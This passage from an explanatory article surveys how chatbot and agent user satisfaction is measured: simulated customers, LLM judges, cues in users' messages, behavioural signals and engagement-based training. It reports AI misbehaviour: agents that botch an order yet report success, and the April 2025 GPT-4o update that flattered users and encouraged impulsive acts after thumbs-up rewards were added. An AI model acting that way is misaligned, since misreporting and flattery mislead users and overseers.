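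The check resembles PARADISE's comparison of a call with its key, but it ignores dialogue costs, and no survey links its result to user satisfaction. Using it to predict satisfaction means assuming that the simulated customer behaves like a real one and that a real customer would be satisfied with a conversation that passes.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested the first assumption with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks whose success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which made the average 50% by design. When American participants played the customer, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

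The average simulated and human success rates are close, but the gap between them at each difficulty level averaged 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from the small number of runs. An agent that completes a task 15% of the time has a 44% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the 0% group were probably possible to complete. The small number of runs does not explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although each group contained only three tasks.

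Success also varied by dialect. It was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap was wider among those aged 55 or over, at 52.1% and 33.4%. A single simulated customer cannot represent both groups. Changing the model that simulated the customer also raised the same agent's score on all the retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

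*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 Americans with 31 simulators in the role of the customer across all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models used as simulators made the task easier than people did.

One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that people wrote more tersely and less politely than GPT-4o did when it played the customer. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%. A person returning an air purifier typed just a name and postcode and took eight turns, whereas GPT-4o explained its request in full sentences and finished in three.

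Simulated customers also make mistakes. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, an automated review found customer errors serious enough to affect the result in 23.9% of conversations with one simulator and 50.0% with another, using the same agent. Such errors make an agent's failure hard to interpret, since the simulated customer may have caused it.

Better simulators are possible. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) gave simulated customers varied personalities, such as terse or sceptical. Annotators judged them to be human 80.4% of the time, and agents trained with them completed 23% more tasks with live users than agents trained with ordinary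 simulators.

These results concern behaviour and task success, and neither study shows that simulated users would give the same ratings as real people. For customer service, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* and *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) both drew their evidence of human behaviour from the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected. A simulator that matches those participants may still not resemble customers elsewhere, or customers with a real problem.

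### Whether a pass predicts a good rating

Zhou and colleagues also tested the second assumption. After each conversation, participants reported whether the agent had completed the task and rated its efficiency and overall performance and their willingness to use it again, among other things. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that had failed τ-bench's check. They judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the conversations that had passed. People were therefore no more likely to report success after a pass than after a failure.

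Refusals explain some of this, because company policy sometimes forbids what the customer wants, and an agent that correctly refuses can pass. Participants reported that some tasks had failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of those conversations had passed. Some failures may also reflect errors in τ-bench itself, which other researchers have documented.

The ratings were nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed. PARADISE found a much stronger relationship between success and ratings on real calls, and several differences might explain this. PARADISE included dialogue costs and fitted its weights to ratings, while τ-bench records only a pass or a failure. Callers in the 1990s could hear the system misunderstand them, but an AI agent can change the wrong order and politely report that everything is done. The participants were also playing a role,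 so they never received a wrong order. Real customers might be angrier about a failure, though often only after they had given their rating.

Simulated customers are no better at supplying the missing ratings. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, its ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale for the agent's overall performance and by 55% for how human the agent seemed.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, found a similar gap between success and satisfaction among outside readers. Three people read 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers in a successor to τ-bench and rated them from 1 to 7. Of the conversations they found satisfying (rated 5 or more), 57.5% had failed the task, compared with 57.3% of all 150, so a satisfying conversation was no more likely to have succeeded than the average one. In a separate set of maths tutoring conversations, 38.7%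 of those that people rated 8 or more out of 10 ended with a wrong answer.

An LLM judge with access to the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database did better than the readers. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% overall. Its average scores also ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates (Spearman correlation 0.94). Among pairs of agents with similar success rates, however, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time.

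These rankings compare a judge with a success check and include no user ratings. Zhou and colleagues collected ratings from the people who had talked to the agent, but they used only one agent. Neither study can therefore show whether agents with higher success rates get better average ratings from users. That seems likely when success rates differ greatly, since people eventually notice if their problems remain unsolved.

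In *PersonaCUABench*, which uses simulated users, agents sometimes completed the original instruction but left the user dissatisfied because the user had requirements that the request did not mention. Only 24% of the 609 clarifying questions that agents asked were about something the user had left out. A success check cannot penalise an agent for ignoring requirements that are missing from the key.

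Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulators to compare agents broadly, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. They also advise reporting task outcomes and user ratings separately.

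## Estimating satisfaction from what users write

Success checks and outside readers both miss part of what users think, but users sometimes express it in their next message. They may thank the chatbot, complain, correct a mistake or rephrase the request. FED, the 2020 metric, predicted such reactions, whereas newer methods analyze the ones users sent. These methods need no reference reply, answer key or survey, so a company can apply them to every conversation it stores.

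*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes undergraduates' complaints, such as "thats still wrong", which were among the strongest signs that a student would not continue. *WildFeedback* (2024) sorts complaints by cause, such as too little detail or paragraphs where the user wanted a list. A complaint is evidence that the user is dissatisfied, but not always that the reply was bad. One dissatisfied student told ChatGPT it was wrong because a friend had scored 84 out of 100, though ChatGPT may have been right.

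### Rubrics learned from labelled conversations

SPUR, a method developed mainly at Microsoft, uses GPT-4 to work out from examples how users express satisfaction. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations labelled as satisfying or dissatisfying and lists up to three ways in which each user showed it.
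2. GPT-4 condenses these lists, batch by batch, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten signs of dissatisfaction.
3. For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides which signs are present and rates from 1 to 10 how much each is likely to matter to the user. The score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

In the shoe-return chat from the first section, GPT-4 might add 6 points for "Yes thank you" and subtract 5 because the customer had to rephrase the request. The score of +1 would suggest that the customer was mildly satisfied, although they were thanking the human employee, not the chatbot.

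Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and on three public datasets. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the labels, weighted by how common each label is.

| Conversations | Who supplied the labels | SPUR | GPT-4 without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | Users, by thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| MWOZ (bookings) | Annotators | 59.0 | 53.6 |
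| SGD (bookings and information) | Annotators | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| ReDial (film recommendations) | Annotators | 66.3 | 57.0 |

Only the Copilot row contains users' own judgments. SPUR did well there after learning from about 400 conversations, but a simple linear model trained on embeddings of the same conversations came close, at 73.3. A reward model reached only 52.7. Lin and colleagues attribute the low score to reward models not learning from the point of view of the person in the conversation.

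For the other three rows, annotators from *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* labeled satisfaction by reading the conversations. The test is circular because the F1 score measures only how well GPT-4 agrees with other outside readers. If GPT-4 and the annotators both mistake politeness for satisfaction, their shared mistake raises the score.

Rubrics also transferred poorly between systems. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Copilot rubric with one learned from each public dataset, F1 rose by 9% to 21%. Inaccurate information caused much of the dissatisfaction with Copilot, whereas users of the booking system more often had to search for themselves or settle for a second choice. Some of the gain may also come from learning the habits of the annotators who labeled the public datasets, since Copilot's labels came from users.

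Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, tested a cheaper method, PRAISE, only on the annotators' labels. GPT-4 proposes signs such as "User declines with 'No'", and a smaller model writes five example messages for each sign. PRAISE then measures how similar a real message's embedding is to those of the examples. A simple statistical model learns a weight for each sign, and PRAISE keeps the signs that improve its predictions. Once trained, PRAISE can rate new messages without a large language model.

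PRAISE correctly labeled 60% of messages in MWOZ as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied, and 66% in each of the other two datasets. Always guessing the most common label would have been right 40% to 50% of the time.

PRAISE may mistake politeness for satisfaction. In one example, a booking assistant said that the dates the user wanted were unavailable and offered to check others. The user declined and added "Thank you". PRAISE classified the user as satisfied, and its explanation relied mainly on the thanks. The user may have been satisfied, but a polite, disappointed user could have written the same words.

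### The tone of developers' prompts

Companies can also measure the tone of users' messages without training a model. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, did this for a coding assistant that Google's developers use. They sampled 372 developers, who had sent about 36,000 messages over nine weeks. A Gemini model labelled the tone of each message after the first in a conversation, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and the researchers treated the label as a rating of the previous reply. The model often labelled pasted error messages as negative, so the researchers had it separate these from the developer's own words.

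The model found a negative tone in about 7% of messages and a positive one in about 1%. Developers had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down for only 0.6% of messages, so tone provided a signal for about 13 times as many messages.

The comparison with the developers' ratings covered only the 32 messages that had both a thumbs rating and a positive or negative tone. The published test statistic implies a correlation of about 0.5 between rating and tone, but with so few messages the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

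A larger check again relied on outsiders. Two of the authors labelled 50 messages per category, and the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time. They counted "thanks!" as a sign of satisfaction and "No, that's wrong" as a sign of dissatisfaction, as a tone classifier would. They even counted an apology in the assistant's next reply as a sign that the developer was unhappy, although chatbots also apologise when nobody has complained.

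The match was 85% for negative messages and 75% for neutral ones. If the 75% means that a quarter of the messages labelled neutral contained a verdict, the model missed verdicts in about 19% of all messages, more than twice the share in which it found them.

Nam and colleagues also tested whether tone predicted continued use. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks of the comparison were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (correlation 0.15). The researchers propose the method as a way to find conversations worth reading, not as a complete measure of satisfaction.

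### Scores read from a model's internal states

While a language model reads text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it uses to predict the next word. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, estimates satisfaction from these numbers instead of asking the model to write a score.

BoRP gives a Qwen model the conversation and a rubric twice, once with the top score filled in and once with the bottom score, and subtracts one hidden state from the other. The topic is the same both times, so the subtraction removes much of the topic's effect and leaves mostly the model's response to the two scores. A regression, which Sun and colleagues fitted to 700 conversations rated by experts, then converts the difference into a rating from 1 to 5.

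| Method | Krippendorff's alpha with the experts |
|---|---|
| BoRP, using Qwen3-14B | 0.80 |
| BoRP, using the smaller Qwen3-8B | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-Max, writing a score | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B, writing a score | 0.62 |

The smaller version of BoRP costs about $4 per 100,000 conversations, compared with $124 for Qwen3-Max, so Alibaba can afford to rate all its traffic.

BoRP's labels are circular like SPUR's, but through more steps. BoRP first uses a Qwen model's hidden states to find conversations that seem extremely good or bad. Qwen3-Max compares the two groups and drafts a rubric, staff revise it, and the experts use it to rate conversations. Sun and colleagues then test how well a Qwen model reproduces the experts' ratings. Because Qwen models were used to select the conversations and draft the rubric, it may be easier for a Qwen model to apply. The users also never said whether they were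 satisfied.

BoRP's performance doesn't come entirely from this loop. On a public dataset whose labels did not come from the experts, its alpha ranged from 0.50 for correctness to 0.75 for complexity. But those are qualities of a reply, so this test doesn't show how well BoRP measures satisfaction. Sun and colleagues expect it to work less well on short conversations in which the user gives no explicit feedback.

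### Tests against users' own labels

Saito and colleagues avoided the circularity by testing on the ChatGPT conversations from the first section, whose labels came from the users themselves. The task was to pick out the 147 of 824 user messages (17.8%) that came right after a disliked reply.

They measured success by average precision, also called the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A program ranks the messages from most to least likely to have followed a disliked reply. At each position in the ranking, precision is the share of messages up to that point that did follow one, and recall is the share of all such messages found so far. If two of ten messages followed disliked replies and the program ranks them first and fifth, precision is 1/1 at the first position and 2/5 at the fifth, so the average precision is 0.7.

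If the messages were ranked at random, about 17.8% of those above any point in a long list would be correct, so the chance level for AUPRC is 17.8%. The chance level depends on the share of messages that followed disliked replies. If that share were a third, an AUPRC of 33% would be no better than chance.

The table shows the AUPRC of three methods, each with four kinds of input. The researchers trained BERT-small, a small language model, on part of the data and prompted GPT-5.1 without examples. The third method, local outlier factor, treats dissatisfied messages as anomalies. It flags a message when its embedding is more isolated than those of the messages nearest to it.

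| Input | BERT-small | GPT-5.1 | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 32.0 | 20.3 | 26.2 |
| User's message | 33.1 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| ChatGPT's reply and user's message | 33.0 | 19.9 | 27.5 |
| User's previous message and user's message | 33.2 | 23.7 | 32.8 |

The best results are nearly twice the chance level, so users' messages contain some information about their dissatisfaction. But on average, only about one in three flagged messages was flagged correctly. These figures may be too high, because messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data. BERT-small did almost as well from ChatGPT's reply alone as from the user's reaction to it, possibly because it had learned which conversations went badly.

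These results look much worse than SPUR's on Copilot, but the two studies used different measures and looked at different users. Copilot users who clicked thumbs up or down chose to give feedback and probably felt strongly, whereas Saito and colleagues' data also include replies that users disliked without saying much about it.

### Why the previous message helps and a new topic misleads

For local outlier factor, adding the user's previous message raised the AUPRC from 20.0 to 32.8. One reason Saito and colleagues suggest is that some complaints are too short to interpret alone. "SHORTER" could be a request for almost anything, but after a request for an Instagram bio it is clearly a reaction to the bio. Dissatisfied messages that were easier to detect with the previous message averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for those that were easy to detect with or without it.

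Second, users may change how they write when they are annoyed. One user asked how to uninstall a program, got only general advice, and then wrote "Isnt there other way to delete it". Saito and colleagues represented each message's style by averaging its word vectors. The style changed more between consecutive messages in the group that benefited from the previous message. Message length may explain part of this difference, because an average over ten words varies more than an average over 27.

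Including the previous message did not help BERT-small or GPT-5.1 estimate satisfaction, and some dissatisfied users don't change their writing style. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, disliked them, and then asked for "5 more", a request that looks just like the first.

GPT-5.1 performed worse when it was given ChatGPT's reply along with the user's message, with its AUPRC falling from 25.9 to 19.9. In one conversation, ChatGPT explained how to write a search function, and the user's next message was a line of code for displaying the results. GPT-5.1 treated the change of subject as a sign of dissatisfaction, although the user had not marked the reply as disappointing. A change of subject is ambiguous because users may leave a topic when they are dissatisfied or when they are satisfied and ready for the next one.

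Corrections can be ambiguous too. A Japanese user told ChatGPT it had the wrong television programme but did not mark the reply as dissatisfying. A Polish user repeated a question about election results almost word for word and was dissatisfied. In Saito and colleagues' 20 Polish, 6 Spanish and 26 Japanese conversations, the previous message gave no clear advantage. These samples are too small to show whether people complain differently in different languages.

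### Feedback in public chat logs

Conversations with users' own labels are rare, but researchers can read large collections without labels. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two of these collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled each user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or neither.

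The table compares their counts with those from the studies above.

| Conversations | What the researchers counted | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Second messages containing any feedback | 88% |
| LMSYS | Second messages containing any feedback | 58% |
| ChatGPT (Saito and colleagues) | Messages after a reply the user disliked | 17.8% |
| Google's coding assistant | Messages with a positive or negative tone | 8% |
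| Google's coding assistant | Messages with a thumbs rating | 0.6% |

Feedback became even more common later in the WildChat and LMSYS conversations, and most of it was negative. But Liu, Zhang and Choi define feedback broadly. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as feedback because it implies the plot fell short, though a user who was pleased with the plot could also write it. A company that counted every such request as dissatisfaction would probably conclude that most of its users were unhappy.

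To study what prompts feedback, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find more examples of it. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so they were not the main cause of complaints. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints were of lower quality than average (less specific, for instance), so the requests themselves may have caused some of the dissatisfaction. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for agreeing to something it should have refused, and they may well have been satisfied.

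In a test, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that the researchers had labeled as containing feedback, which makes these comparisons less certain.

Liu, Zhang and Choi then tested whether feedback could improve a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to requests that had drawn complaints, using either the request alone or the complaint as well. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with the new replies, and GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer and more complex ones.

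| New replies used in training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To requests that drew complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on users' complaints improved results on MT-Bench but made them considerably worse on WildBench. This may be because the model learns from complaints to guess at what users want but didn't ask for. That helps when a question is short and vague, but WildBench's questions already state what the user wants, so a model that guesses may stray from the instructions. Liu, Zhang and Choi also suggest that learning from past failures may help more on easy tasks. They did not test either explanation.

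Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that evaluation by language models hides the value of feedback. They had two models revise 1,000 replies that real users had criticised, both with and without seeing the criticism. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 53% with it and 26% without. A Gemini 3.1 Pro judge then compared pairs in which only the revision that used the criticism had fixed the problem. It preferred that revision in 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's pairs and 54% of Qwen's.

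The judge was given the user's request but not the criticism, so it could not account for wishes the user mentioned only later. It also made mistakes when the answer did not depend on taste. The researchers planted errors in correct replies, and when only one of Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions fixed the error, the judge chose that revision 55% of the time.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these percentages suggest, because a language model decided whether each problem was resolved. On real conversations, its decisions agreed only slightly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions without training a model, so they have not shown that better evaluation would reverse the WildBench result.

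Before the experiment, the researchers removed criticism that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the criticism would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest is of little use for training a general model, but it still reflects the satisfaction of the users who wrote it.

### Users who write nothing

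All these methods depend on the user writing another message. In the study at Google, a third of the conversations contained only one message from the developer, so there was no reaction to analyse. Saito and colleagues had to drop 50 of their 157 English conversations because the user had left right after a disliked reply. The methods therefore miss these users, who may have been among the most dissatisfied.

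Users who comment may also differ from those who don't. Lin and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback over a week of Copilot use and found that users gave more of their praise by clicking and more of their complaints in writing. Written comments would therefore make users look less satisfied than clicks would.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, that 40% of them complain, and that 5% of the satisfied users send thanks. The company receives 80 complaints and 40 thank-you messages, so two-thirds of the comments are negative although 80% of the users are satisfied. If complaints rise to 120 the next month, there may be 300 dissatisfied users, or there may still be 200, of whom 60% now complain.

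Trends over many conversations are therefore informative only if users remain about as willing to comment. Randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot makes this more plausible, because the two groups should be equally inclined to complain. But the versions themselves can still change how people write. A chatbot that ends every reply by asking whether it helped will probably receive more thanks without making users more satisfied.

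In Alibaba's experiments, replacing an older yes-or-no estimate of satisfaction with BoRP's scores reduced the variance of the results by a further 4.5%, about as much as adding 5% more users would. The lower variance is useful for a company running many experiments, but it doesn't show that the scores match what users felt.

The estimates are also useful for finding conversations to read. Tone analysis at Google flagged about 2,500 negative messages, while developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times. If 85% of the flags are correct, the company has more than 2,000 real complaints to learn from, whether or not they are typical.

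A single user's silence is weak evidence that they are satisfied. In the example above, 880 of the 1,000 users write no comment, and 120 of those 880 are dissatisfied. A user's silence therefore lowers the chance that they are dissatisfied only from 20% to about 14%.

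## Estimating satisfaction from what users do

Of the 880 silent users in the example above, some stayed, some left, some came back later, and a few clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Companies can record this behaviour without asking users anything, but most of it can be interpreted in at least two ways.

| Behaviour | If the user is satisfied | If the user is not |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | They are absorbed or getting a lot done | The chatbot keeps misunderstanding them |
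| Leaving early | They got what they came for | They gave up |
| Coming back | It helped last time | They have no alternative, or the problem is still there |
| Thumbs-up | The reply helped | The reply was flattering but useless |
| Lively voice | They are enjoying the chat | They are angry |
| Reading a reply to the end | It interests them | They are still looking for the answer |

A thumbs-down is clearer, though some users click it when they dislike a correct answer. Few users click either thumb. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 1% to 3%.

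### Staying, leaving and coming back

In the search study by Chu and colleagues, where people played the assistant, satisfying conversations were longer, averaging 3.15 replies compared with 2.62 for dissatisfying ones. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, found the opposite in about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant. Each extra turn was associated with a rating about 0.08 points lower on a five-point scale, and 0.11 points lower when the user wanted help with a technical problem. In brainstorming, the number of turns had no clear link to ratings.

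Users' reasons for continuing may explain the difference. Someone who likes a book recommendation may ask where to buy the book, while someone with a broken printer usually writes again because the last suggestion failed.

Leaving early is just as ambiguous. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But many ChatGPT users in Saito and colleagues' study left right after a reply they disliked.

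OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Returning is harder to fake than a polite "thank you", but it takes weeks to observe and is difficult to trace to any one reply. People also return out of habit, or because their employer pays for the tool.

### A model of the decision to continue or stop

Chu and colleagues tried to separate the two reasons for leaving. In their model, a user continues after a reply only if they still have patience and don't yet have enough information:

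probability of continuing after reply t = pₜ × (1 − sₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability that the user still has patience, and sₜ is the probability that they are already satisfied. Suppose one user has pₜ = 0.9 and sₜ = 0.8, and another has pₜ = 0.2 and sₜ = 0.1. Each continues with a probability of 0.18, since 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) and 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) are equal. Both will probably stop, the first most likely because they are satisfied and the second because they have run out of patience.

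Chu and colleagues' model needs information about the replies to tell a user's satisfaction from their patience. In its best version, satisfaction depends on outside readers' ratings of the earlier replies and on how long those replies were, while patience depends on the replies' length and position. An earlier reply affects satisfaction less as the conversation goes on, but its effect on patience doesn't fade. Chu and colleagues fitted the model to users' decisions to continue or stop. They then combined the patience left at the end with the satisfaction after each reply into one score for the conversation.

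They tested the score on pairs of conversations in which the same user was satisfied with one and dissatisfied with the other. Random guessing would pick the satisfying one half the time.

| How the conversation score was calculated | From outsiders' ratings of replies | From users' own ratings of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple median | 64.6% | 86.3% |
| Weighted average with adjustments | 69.6% | 88.3% |
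| Continue-or-stop model | 70.1% | 86.9% |

The model gained 5.5 points over the simple median of outsiders' ratings. A weighted average that gave early replies more weight and accounted for conversation length achieved all but half a point of that gain, and half a point is too small to matter with 767 pairs in each test. When users had rated the replies themselves, the model added almost nothing.

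Users' behaviour thus shows a little of what outsiders cannot see. Outsiders and users disagreed most about the length of replies, and here it helps to know whether the user continued the conversation. Every conversation in which the user continued for at least four more turns after a reply of 20 words or fewer was satisfying, so the short reply had evidently not put them off.

### The shape of a conversation

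Gooding and Grefenstette estimate satisfaction from what they call conversational geometry. Their method, TRACE, turns each message into an embedding, then measures the distances between embeddings and the timing of messages. If the assistant's replies are very similar to one another, it may be stuck. A large distance between consecutive messages indicates an abrupt change of subject. TRACE also measures whether the replies move closer to the goal the participant had described in a sentence. A statistical model then predicts the participant's rating from these measurements.

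In one conversation, a user wanted to chat about what was on television. The assistant named the wrong episode, apologised, failed again and apologised in similar words. The user changed the subject and soon left with "Thanks for talking to me." A method based on the user's words could rate the conversation as satisfying because of the thanks, but TRACE would detect the repeated apology and the jump in topic.

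The researchers tested TRACE on 5,423 pairs of conversations from 76 users, always on users whose data it had not trained on. It picked the conversation that the user had rated higher 68.2% of the time. A language model that read the whole transcript was right 70.0% of the time, and combining the two raised accuracy to 80.2%. TRACE was more accurate than the language model on brainstorming conversations (74.4% against 67.5%). The language model was more accurate on conversations about accessibility problems (75.1% against 70.6%), where people said more openly whether they were satisfied.

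If the two methods made independent errors and their scores were roughly bell-shaped, the best combination would be right about 76% of the time. The combined result is higher than that, possibly because the language model gave many conversations the same score and TRACE broke the ties. Accuracy also varied a lot between users, with a standard deviation of 16 to 20 points for each method.

TRACE does not use the wording directly, which Gooding and Grefenstette present as a privacy advantage, but a program still has to read the text to calculate the embeddings. An ordinary chatbot also has no description of the user's goal. The method is most useful for finding what goes wrong. Ratings were lowest when a good first reply was followed by an erratic conversation, and highest when a poor start was followed by a stable one.

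### Tone of voice

Voice assistants can also estimate satisfaction from how people sound. In *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, Amazon researchers Kim, Levy and Liu (2020) studied this in conversations between Alexa customers and chatbots from a university competition. After each conversation, the customer rated from 1 to 5 how they felt about talking to the chatbot again. For 952 conversations, at least three annotators listened to each thing the customer said and rated how excited, how positive and how satisfied with Alexa the customer sounded, considering both the voice and the words.

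The average satisfaction rating for a conversation had a Spearman correlation of 0.28 with the customer's own rating. The correlation was 0.26 for positivity and only 0.04 for excitement, probably because both delighted and angry people sound excited. The annotators' direct guesses of the customer's overall rating had a correlation of 0.22.

A program that estimated these emotions from the audio and an automatic transcript reached a correlation of 0.24 on a larger set of 6,308 conversations. The program needs no annotators, but this correlation is too low to identify individual unhappy customers. The researchers also left out conversations in which the customer and chatbot spoke fewer than five times in total, so the results don't cover how people sound when they give up almost at once.

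### Mouse and eye movements

Chang and colleagues paid 59 crowdworkers to type questions to chatbots about topics from Wikipedia while software recorded mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking. In 695 cases, the workers saw two replies side by side and chose the better one. The researchers then trained programs to predict these choices.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
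|---|---|
| Text of the question and replies | 55.5% |
| Eye movements and text features, no mouse | 60.9% |
| Mouse movements and text features, no eyes | 62.7% |
| Both | 64.2% |

The text was a poor guide to which reply workers preferred, because all the replies came from capable models and seldom contained obvious errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right only 53% of the time when judging from the text. Workers tended to spend more time on the reply they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data was informative mainly for long replies, which people have to scroll to read. For short replies, the program relied more on eye data.

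The 64.2% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the cases they later tested on. Without that selection, the accuracy was 60.7%. The 695 cases are too few to show that mouse data is more informative than eye data.

Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and a GPT-4.1-mini judge scored the models' replies from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from mouse movements and text features raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text alone and 0.11 for the workers' actual choices. It is odd that predicted choices worked better than real ones. The researchers' explanation is that each prediction has a confidence level, so training can give more weight to the clear cases. But an LLM judge supplied the scores, so they don't show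 that the workers would have been more satisfied.

This kind of tracking also raises a privacy problem. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to record mouse and eye movements without users' consent.

### Chatbots trained on engagement

Some developers have used behaviour to train chatbots as well as evaluate them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked with Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots for entertainment. They trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour, and the chatbot used it to discard low-scoring candidate replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and over 30% more users came back.

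Chat length measures engagement rather than satisfaction. Longer chats may well mean happier users in an entertainment app, but an argument can also keep people talking. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used recorded conversations with Meta's BlenderBot chatbot to favour replies that were likely to get certain reactions. People generally preferred the new replies to the old ones. However, favouring replies that prolonged the conversation produced more controversial or unfriendly messages, while favouring those that drew a positive reaction produced fewer.

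By 2025 the same approach was being used in far larger products. OpenAI wrote that it does not judge ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, but it had begun training the model on another behavioural signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28 and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't.

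OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the other signals and 0.3 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.7. If thumbs have a weight of 0.25, the honest reply wins by 0.875 to 0.775. If they have a weight of 1, the flattering reply wins by 1.3 to 1.1, even though the thumbs data are the same.

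OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and it called its account an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, so thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause.

OpenAI's evaluations did not prevent the release of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Automatic test results generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of a small group given the new version with that of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

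The A/B test may have measured satisfaction correctly, but satisfaction is different from benefit (see the first section). A user who enjoys hearing that an impulsive plan is brilliant can be satisfied and still be worse off.

### Whether users rate flattery higher

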